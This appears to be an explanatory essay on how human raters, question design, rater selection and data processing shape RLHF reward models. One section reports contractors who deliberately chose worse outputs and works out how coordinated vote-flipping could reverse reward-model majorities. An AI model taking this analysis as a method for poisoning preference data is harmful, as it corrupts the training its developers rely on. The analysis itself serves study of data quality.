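If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict in 40 pairs and the rater sides with "avoid harm" in 30, the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 0.75, and the reverse is 0.25. A principle is absolute if the rater sides with it in every conflict with another principle. Buyl and his co-authors rank all the principles at once by giving each a weight, using the same logistic formula that turns raters' choices into rewards. A supremacy of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between two weights.

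They applied these measures to two public datasets of human choices, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's early data and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so they used 21 from Collective Constitutional AI and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which reply in each pair followed each principle better. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of the pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference.

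Where there was a consensus among principles, human raters went against it 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the Peking data. When principles conflicted in the Anthropic data, raters tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle always prevailed. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" ranked low, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm.

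The table adds the results for AI models. The last two columns show how often a model ranked two principles in the opposite order from the human raters. A random ranking would do so about 50% of the time.

| Source of the choices | Against consensus, Anthropic data | Against consensus, Peking data | Opposite ranking, Anthropic data | Opposite ranking, Peking data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
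| Reward model from Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model from Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models ranked priorities in an order fairly close to the human one. In the Anthropic data, they also went against the consensus less often than the raters did, as one would expect if some of the raters' departures were random errors that average out in training.

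Training language models against these reward models did not bring them closer to the raters' priorities. In all four comparisons, the models ended up slightly further from the human ranking, though by less than the standard error. Buyl and colleagues write that both Llama-3 and Mistral went against the consensus more than half the time, but in their own figures Mistral did so only 8 to 9% of the time on the Anthropic data.

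This part of the study is hard to interpret because RLHF trains a model to write replies, while the experiment asked the models to judge other people's pairs. A small model could learn to write careful answers and still be a poor judge. Llama's 67% is worse than chance, so it may reflect trouble with the question format more than a preference for cruel replies. The larger models in the table did better, but companies have since replaced them with far more capable ones.

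A bigger weakness is that GPT-4o supplied the judgements that made up the consensus, which is why it almost never went against it. For everyone else, "arbitrariness" means disagreement with GPT-4o's reading of 21 principles that Anthropic's crowdworkers had never seen. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 don't favour either response. Buyl and his co-authors acknowledge that applying even one principle, such as "reject cruelty", can itself take discretion.

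The 28.9% is therefore a poor measure of how often raters deliberately departed from the principles. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their own crowdworkers, so ordinary mistakes and close calls could account for much of it. The two datasets differ in too many other ways to tell whether the Peking figure is lower because more structured rating tasks keep raters closer to the principles. The Peking dataset sorts harms into named categories and has separate ratings for helpfulness and safety.

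One general argument in the paper is stronger than its numbers. An organiser can add principles to cover cases the existing ones miss, but the new principles will probably conflict with some of the old ones. Removing or narrowing controversial principles reduces conflict but leaves more pairs that no principle covers. Raters therefore still have to make some decisions themselves, however long the guide becomes. This may be why the Project Lily contractor saw guidelines that kept changing and contradicted each other, although careless drafting would also explain it.

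Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Courts build up precedents slowly and can correct them, whereas a rater's choice enters the training data without reasons and can affect millions of conversations. They describe the result as a "kangaroo court" in which annotators have unchecked power. Miceli and colleagues saw image labellers who had hardly any power and deferred to the client on almost everything. The difference is partly because these labellers worked under detailed orders and close review, while Anthropic had mostly left its crowdworkers to interpret "harmless" for themselves. A rater can also have discretion over a single choice without power over the outcome, since the organiser can change the guide or discard the batch.

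### Raters who break the rules

A week after the story on Project Lily, 404 Media reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for secretly using AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. According to one document, more than 10,000 people worked on these projects. Two contractors said firms had removed people for using AI, and one of them called it the surest way to get thrown out. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

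The documents include rules for the reviewers who audit other contractors. Reviewers must not use AI-detection software, which the guide calls unreliable, or any AI tool of their own, including Grammarly. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because the contractor could then hide it better. This secrecy makes sense for catching people, but it means an honest contractor whose style looks suspicious can't respond to the specific reasons for the suspicion. How often reviewers accuse the wrong person is unknown.

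Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it hires experts for their judgement, forbids them to use language models, and removes them immediately when it confirms a breach. AI judgements are much cheaper than human ones, so if the guides settled every answer, a company could save most of the money by giving the guides to an AI model. Paying people makes sense only if they contribute something the written rules lack or make different mistakes from an AI. When a contractor secretly gives the task to a chatbot, the company pays the human price for AI feedback and doesn't know which model produced it.

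A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. In the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people rated the same kind of material, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

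Simple arithmetic mostly supports the contractor's doubt. Suppose that a share s of raters always pick the output they think is worse, and that their real opinions are no different from everyone else's. If a share p of all raters honestly prefer A, the share of recorded votes for A becomes:

(1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p)

If 5% of raters deliberately reversed their votes, a 70% majority would appear in the data as 68%. It would remain a majority until half the raters were saboteurs. Raters who choose at random do about half as much damage. The effect is larger where almost everyone agrees, because wrong votes have more effect when there would otherwise be hardly any. If 98% of honest raters would reject a dangerous reply, the same 5% of saboteurs would cut the gap in reward from about 3.9 to 2.6.

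Saboteurs could have more effect by agreeing on a target. On a question that splits raters 52 to 48, a little over two raters in a hundred could reverse the majority by changing sides, and training would then amplify the reversal. The contractor did not describe this kind of coordination. A single person also has more influence in a small team. In the group that produced most of Anthropic's early data, each worker supplied around 4% of the total on average.

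Honest raters may also depart from the guide because they lack the time or training to follow it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 long interviews. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Many had a set time for each task, and more than half of those workers felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Workers also complained about their lack of control over the job, including unclear evaluation metrics.

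The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour, less than a third of the reported rate on Project Lily. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The survey is small, covers data work other than rating chatbots, and comes from a union with an interest in the findings, so its percentages may not hold for raters in general. Casilli reports that in May 2023 a contract worker for the data firm Appen also complained about time, writing to the US Congress that the pace of the work would make Bard, then Google's chatbot, "faulty" and "dangerous".

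## How do the options, the wording and the scale change the answer?

A rater who compares two chatbot replies is answering a survey question that the organiser wrote, so D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth analyse RLHF as survey design. Pollsters have long known that a question's wording, its place in the questionnaire and the answer options can change the result even when nobody's opinion has changed.

Kern and colleagues showed in 2023 that the design of a task also affects how people label data for AI, which they called annotation sensitivity. Their raters judged 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using five versions of the task, and produced 44,900 ratings. They found that annotation sensitivity also affected the performance of models trained on the labels. Reiter, Kern and colleagues re-analysed the ratings in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026). Raters marked about 6 percentage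 points fewer tweets as offensive when the task asked about both qualities together. Across the five versions, the variance in the share of tweets that raters marked was 13 to 15 times what sampling error alone would produce.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement that varies with the item, the rater, the situation in which the rater works and the relationships among raters. Organisers design the situation, so they control that source most directly.

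The design of the task also affects the labels when the raters are AI models. Reiter and colleagues also gave the 3,000 tweets to seven language models, in 12 versions of the task. When a model repeated the same version, it mostly reproduced its own labels, with a median kappa of 0.91 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 the level expected by chance). Between versions, the median fell to 0.76. The models marked more tweets as offensive when asked about both qualities together, whereas people marked fewer. An organiser therefore can't assume that an AI rater will respond to a question in the same way as the people it was tested on.

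### Answers without a settled opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many ratings do not record a preference. They accept that raters probably have stable views when one reply is clearly better than the other. But they doubt this holds for harder matters such as political neutrality, harm and emotional support, where companies most want to know what people value.

Some raters give an answer without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. People do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers, as if many had replied at random. In one AI dataset, a rater scored the same exchange three times, giving the model's reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The user had written "Hello"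 and the model had offered to help.

In other cases people form a preference only when someone asks, using whatever considerations come to mind. They judge a medical treatment differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who scored a model's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could look balanced or evasive, and the score may have depended on which the rater noticed first.

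Raters with firm views may still understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical, so they could choose three different replies for the user panicking about a presentation. Tests of consistency can't detect this, because each rater could make the same choice again next week. Organisers would need to interview raters, or check statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item. Ghafouri and colleagues say the remedy is to improve the question, because a model that adapted to each rater's supposed values would be adapting to a misunderstanding. But an organiser who removes the ambiguity by defining "helpful" also decides which kind of help counts.

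The scale can matter as much as the wording. In experiments going back to 1971, people who chose A over B directly sometimes gave B the higher score on a numerical scale. A rater might likewise pick the sympathetic reply to the panicking user when comparing the two, but give the blunt one a higher score when rating each separately. Which reply the model learned to give would then depend on the format. Ghafouri and colleagues rely on the older experiments for this point. Ali and colleagues compared five-point and binary scales for AI ratings as part of a study of raters' demographics.

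Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can also change the distribution of answers dramatically. If a form requires a winner, raters who have no preference must still pick one, and the reward model learns from that choice as it would from any other.

### How often raters contradict themselves

To see how common such answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases where one rater had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

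By this measure, 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The figure for PRISM was 136 of 683 (20%), but this is hard to reconcile with other reported results. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, and the average gap across all pairs was 23.7 points. If four-fifths of the gaps were below 15 points, the rest would have to average nearly 60. Both datasets contain inconsistent ratings, but the extent of the problem in PRISM is uncertain.

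They then looked at the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, the reply and the model were exactly the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as mistakes in doing the task, and one as a real opinion that had not settled. The non-attitudes are therefore 57% of these inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The sorting was partly circular, because the researchers used the content to tell the categories apart and assumed that nobody could have a view on a greeting. PRISM raters saw several replies at once, so a greeting's score may also have depended on the replies next to it.

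PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the two requests equally dangerous, but someone who knows little about reactors could easily mistake the second for an engineering question.

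Inattention is a simpler explanation for these contradictions, and it probably accounts for some of them. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the wording and the kind of content. But passing a check only shows that a rater was attentive at that moment.

### Who counts as a reliable rater

An organiser can change the results by removing inconsistent raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average harm ratings also rose, because the raters who contradicted themselves most had been the most lenient.

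The size of that rise is less clear. In their summary, Ghafouri and colleagues say that filtering moved average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. In their detailed results, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If both halves counted equally toward the overall average, removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

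Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The scale might produce some of this pattern. A rater who gives almost every prompt 95 or 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale can easily differ by 15 points between ratings of the same prompt. A consistency filter would then favour people who rate almost everything as harmful, whether or not they judge more carefully. The paper does not show that the filtered verdicts are more accurate, and leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

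Whoever chooses the filter therefore has some control over the result. Without altering any ratings, a laboratory that wanted a more cautious model could drop inconsistent raters and call this quality control, while one that wanted a more permissive model could keep everyone and say that it respected all its raters. The verdicts that flipped would mostly be on prompts that closely divided raters, where training amplifies a small change most. In PluriHarms, raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency, so an organiser could not easily screen for it at recruitment and would have to decide whom to drop after seeing the ratings.

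Ghafouri and colleagues would rather handle each kind of failure separately. They suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, redesigning questions that produce unstable answers, and training on preferences that stay the same when questions are repeated and reworded. Repeating a small share of the items would be enough to start. These repeats would also help outsiders check a company's filter, provided the company published the ratings it removed.

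### Steering raters through the question

Some researchers influence raters on purpose. Every training method assumes some rule by which people turn what they want into choices, and if people follow a different rule, the method learns the wrong rewards. Researchers usually try to find a better rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people follow the rule the method already used.

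They used a simple game in which a vehicle drives across a grid. In the version they use as an illustration, each move costs a point, a coin is worth one point and reaching the goal is worth 50. People first learned the scoring, then compared pairs of short paths. Two rules could explain their choices. Under one, they prefer the path that collects more points. Under the other, they prefer the path with less regret, which measures how far its moves fall short of the best possible play. Both rules use the same logistic function as a reward model:

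P(A beats B) = logistic(points in A − points in B)

P(A beats B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose that on path A a vehicle picks up a coin but drives three squares away from the goal, for a total of −2. On path B it drives three squares straight towards the goal without reaching it, for a total of −3. The points rule favours A, giving it a 73% probability of being preferred. The regret rule favours B, because no moves on B are wasted.

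In the first experiment, the screen showed each path's points or its regret, but nobody told the raters to use the number. In the second, raters learned to calculate one of the two and practised with feedback. In the third, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" One follow-up tested the training in a new game, and another tested the question in a game with tunnels that moved the vehicle at random.

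| What changed | Rule the researchers wanted | Raters (changed / control) | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
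| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Points | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, game with tunnels | Expected outcome | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, game with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing people a number changed their choices, and so did training them, at least in the game they had trained on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Changing the question had weaker and less predictable effects. In the tunnel game, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people think about where the vehicle would probably end up, but it moved them significantly towards the regret rule.

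The groups in the training and question experiments were tiny and heavily selected. For the question experiment, the researchers recruited 60 people and removed 33, mostly for misunderstanding the game or ceasing to pay attention, and they gave up looking for a tenth person in each group. Failing to find an effect with nine people is weak evidence that there is none. The results also may not carry over to chatbots, because in most language-model training people judge single replies, where the competing rules largely coincide.

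Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this influence as an improvement, and say that it changes how people express their goals without changing the goals. They could test whether it helped in their game because they had taught everyone the correct scoring and could check whether the learned rewards led to good driving. Chatbot replies have no agreed score to check against. If raters picked one reply when asked what would comfort the panicking user now, and another when asked what would help most tomorrow, researchers could not tell from the data which reply was closer to what the raters cared about.

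Raters' beliefs about the AI can also affect their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The researchers had led some of them to think differently about the car's abilities, and this significantly changed which driving they preferred. The introduction to a task can therefore influence the ratings.

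### When people know they are training an AI

Telling people that their answers will train an AI can change those answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they find unfair.

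In the first experiment, 110 people heard that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and 103 heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3. In a second experiment, one group learned that the AI they trained would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, so self-interest does not explain the effect.

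Rejecting an unfair offer cost these participants at most 15 cents, because they received only 5% of one randomly chosen round. People might be less generous with more money at stake. The reminder that an AI was learning from them also included a picture of a webcam, which the control group never saw. Feeling watched could explain some of the difference.

The same team found the same basic result in five later experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Participants who had trained an AI still behaved differently when they came back and heard that their choices would no longer train one. In three further experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned them more both immediately and later.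 They conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about the future, and that the experiment may just have brought out their usual dislike of unfair offers.

Paid chatbot raters nearly always know they are training a model. If they behave like Treiman's participants, their ratings partly express how they think an AI should behave, which may differ from what they would enjoy using. That suits raters who have authority in Coyne's sense, but it would mislead a company that wanted to learn what users like.

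### Replies that raters never see

Even a perfectly worded question can only reveal preferences among the replies shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, a religious rater can choose the kindest but can't report that a faith-based reply is missing.

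The arithmetic of the reward model shows why more raters would not help. Suppose that a reply's reward is w × f plus a score for everything else, where f is the amount of religious comfort it contains and w is how much raters value that comfort. The reward model learns only from differences:

r(A) − r(B) = w × (f(A) − f(B)) + difference in everything else

If neither reply mentions religion, f(A) and f(B) are both zero and w drops out of the equation. A million votes on such pairs would leave the value of religious comfort unknown. The reward model will still score a religious reply, but the score will be a guess based on other features.

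Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how narrow the range of replies people usually choose from is. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked a favourite from four replies. Three were designed to express different values, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama model. Most prompts tested two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

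People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. Models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned the other way in Hindi.

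The 41% is a rough guide because the people chose among prepared replies while the models wrote freely, and GPT-4o classified prepared replies correctly only 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. The researchers also selected prompts on which values could differ, so the gap would probably be smaller for a request to fix a spreadsheet. How often the models offered an alternative is a more direct measure. When a model generated four replies to one prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases and security values in 30%. Making word choice more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

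As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", so that each reply would differ from the others. They call this negatively correlated sampling. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded reply rose to 53%, although the request had named neither value.

To test whether the wider choice affected training, they built three datasets from PRISM's prompts. One used ordinary replies from a single Llama model, another used PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and the third used the deliberately varied replies from Llama. GPT-4o, acting as a rater who held a given value, then picked the reply in each pair that fitted that value better. Models fine-tuned on either set of ordinary replies beat the original model about half the time, no better than chance. Models fine-tuned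 on the varied replies won about 70 to 90% of comparisons, so asking one model for variety helped more than using ordinary replies from 21 models.

GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so no person confirmed that the retrained models suited people with those values. But the design isolates the effect of the options well, because the prompts and the judge stayed the same while the replies changed. It is good evidence that a narrow range of replies can stop training from picking up a preference, even when the rater expresses it with complete consistency.

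The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. On the first turn of each conversation, a rater saw three deliberately varied replies and one default reply. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so it is possible to see where raters disagree. Anthropic's early public data had only one rater per prompt.

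Widening the options still leaves the organiser in charge of them. Someone has to write the request for variety, and the replies depend on how a model interprets "diverse". Even with the new method, four in ten sets had no traditional reply. A laboratory could keep a view out of its model without any rule against it, by never generating a reply that expressed it, and the preference data would not show that anyone had wanted one. Raters need some way to object to the whole set. In Community Alignment, raters explained their choice in their own words in 44% of the comparisons, and they could use these comments to describe the reply they would have preferred. A standard reward model does not use such comments, so they affect training only if the organiser reads them or chooses a method that can use them.

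## How does the choice of raters change the trained model?

Organisers decide whose answers the model learns from when they recruit people, screen the applicants, and later choose whom to keep. A well-worded question and a wide range of replies do not settle this.

Recruitment limits the pool to people who use a particular website, read the language of the task, accept the pay and have the time. Screening is often a test. If the test includes questions on which careful people disagree, it selects raters for their opinions as well as their care. Even a short test can change the pool a great deal.

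An example with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose 1,000 people apply. Half agree with the organisers on 80% of contested items and half on 60%. The organisers set a 20-item test and pass anyone who matches their own answers on at least 15 items. That is 75%, the same rough cut-off that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT contractors. An applicant who agrees with the organisers at rate p passes with probability:

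P(pass) = sum over k = 15 to 20 of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of 20. The result is about 80% for the first group and 13% for the second. The last row of the table adds a later check of the same kind, which uses new items to test raters already at work.

| Stage | From the 80% group | From the 60% group | Share from the 80% group | Average agreement with organisers |
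|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 50% | 70% |
| Passed the test | 402 | 63 | 86% | 77% |
| Kept after a second check | 323 | 8 | 98% | 80% |

Recruiting more widely would only partly offset this. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants belonged to the group that agrees more, they would still make up 73% of those who passed.

The effect on the model is largest where applicants divide evenly. Suppose that on another set of questions half the applicants side with the organisers 60% of the time and half 40%, so overall support is 50%. Admitting only those who score at least 12 on a 20-item test would raise support among raters to 58%. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and a starting model that favours neither answer, full optimisation would then produce a model that gives the organisers' answer about 97% of the time, even though every rater answered sincerely and nobody altered a rating.

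A low score doesn't show why an applicant did badly, because misreading one item in five gets the same mark as disagreeing on one in five. Organisers who only want to catch carelessness can avoid this problem by testing applicants on items with settled answers.

Once raters have started work, it can be hard for them to tell what they must do to keep it. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of people doing this work for a feature extracted in Longreads. He found that earning decent money depended on speed, luck, expertise and each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". A rater who pauses over a hard case may do badly on such metrics, however good the judgement is.

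### Training models on different groups

Researchers can test whether the mix of raters changes a model by training copies of it on different people's ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, did this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each person read five exchanges with a chatbot and rated each reply on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

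All the prompts were about gender, and a model without safety training wrote the replies. For some replies, the researchers told the model to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, so that the replies would express different values.

The researchers' own sample illustrates the three steps. They accepted only people with a Prolific approval rating above 95%, then removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving suspiciously uniform answers. The final sample still had few conservatives and older adults.

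Ali and colleagues write in their summary that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. The regression tables show that this is an odds ratio of 0.82, a smaller difference than "18% less toxic" suggests. If half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would. The odds of a higher score for emotional awareness were 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% greater for Black than for White participants. If half of liberals and half of White participants scored a reply above a given level, about 56% of conservatives and 59% of Black participants would.

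Most group comparisons showed no clear difference. The regressions included 14 comparisons on each of the five scales, and seven of the 70 were significant at the 5% level; chance alone would produce three or four. Some of the seven were too strong to plausibly be due to chance, including the gender gap on stereotypical bias and the gap between Black and White participants on sensitivity. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any scale.

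The researchers then fine-tuned seven small models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using equal numbers of ratings from each group. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the models' new replies. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 3.4 points lower than those trained on men's. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change a model's emotional awareness.

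These results do not show that Black and conservative raters trained less considerate models. These raters had given the original replies higher marks for emotional awareness, so their ratings may have changed the models less. GPT-4o-mini's scores may also match White and liberal raters' idea of emotional awareness more closely. Two human experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 85% of them, but their check does not show how the groups themselves would have judged the new replies.

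### Technical choices with larger effects

In three more experiments, Ali and colleagues used everyone's ratings but varied how they processed them. To make all the toxicity results comparable, the table gives differences in percentage points, or hundredths of a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the researchers changed | Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women or men | 3.4 |
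| Rating scale | Five points or two | 4.4 |
| Disagreement | Every rating or the majority vote | 8.4 |
| Disagreement | Every rating or unanimous ratings only | 20.3 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 13.9 |

In each row, the first option produced the less toxic model. The rating scale mattered only slightly more than the raters' gender, while the handling of disagreement and the training method mattered much more.

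For the scale experiment, the researchers converted the five-point answers to three points (agree, neutral, disagree) or to two by dropping the neutral answers. Training on the five-point answers reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained models, while the three-point answers reduced it by 22.5 and the two-point answers by 19.8. The comparison measures how much of the reduction is lost when organisers simplify answers they have already collected. People who saw only two options from the start might have answered differently.

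The disagreement experiment compared five ways of dealing with several ratings of the same reply:

- keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points
- averaging the ratings reduced it by 22.9
- taking the majority vote reduced it by 15.8
- keeping one person's rating reduced it by 14.6
- keeping only replies on which everyone agreed reduced it by 3.9

Extra data alone probably doesn't explain why keeping every rating worked better than taking a majority vote. Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as much data, but averaging leaves only one label per reply, as a majority vote does, and it worked nearly as well as keeping everything. An average preserves some information about how strongly the group leaned, which a majority vote discards. Keeping only the replies with unanimous ratings probably did so badly partly because few were left, since raters disagreed on about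 85% of replies.

The last experiment trained for low toxicity and high emotional awareness together. It compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several replies and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. DPO cut toxicity by 15.9 points and GRPO by 2.0. DPO raised emotional awareness by 8.4 points and GRPO by 2.9. The two methods needed the ratings in different forms, so the gap may depend partly on how the researchers prepared the data.

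An organiser who recruits a balanced panel can therefore lose much of the panel's contribution at a later step. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much the panel itself matters. Every prompt concerned gender, which made differences between men and women unusually likely to appear, so the result may not carry over to requests for recipes or legal advice. Each reply had only 3.1 raters on average. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and had not been given the usual safety training, so their toxicity had more room to fall than a commercial chatbot's.

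Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The comparison between Black and White raters included at most 138 Black participants. Each person saw only five random replies, so the two groups partly rated different replies. Training models on ratings from two random samples of the same group would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

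### Who speaks and what they talk about

When raters write their own prompts, the choice of raters also affects which subjects the data cover. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to record both who the raters are and what they talk about. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, and had them hold up to six conversations with chatbots. Participants could talk about anything in two conversations, something important to them in two, and something controversial in two. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made a reply good.

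The sample included groups matched to the British and American censuses by age, ethnicity and gender, and the researchers recruited separately in 33 other countries. Still, the participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all used English. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, so people who do not do online tasks could not take part.

Background had some influence on what people talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than participants from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested for links between topics and participants' background or other characteristics. About 11% of these links were significant, at a level where chance would produce about 1%. But a mix of people raised most topics.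 In 84% of the clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as varied as a random draw would be.

People judged replies differently even when they had asked the same question, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked. The disagreement in the scores therefore does not come only from people choosing different subjects.

The ranking of the 21 models changed depending on which participants were sampled. One of Mistral's models rose seven places among participants in Africa, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of these changes may be noise, because the best-rated of the top ten models often differed between random samples of 100 people.

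Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a panel choose one model for everyone. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative samples, as well as panels of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over. For each panel, they looked at how the rest of the population had rated the panel's highest-rated model.

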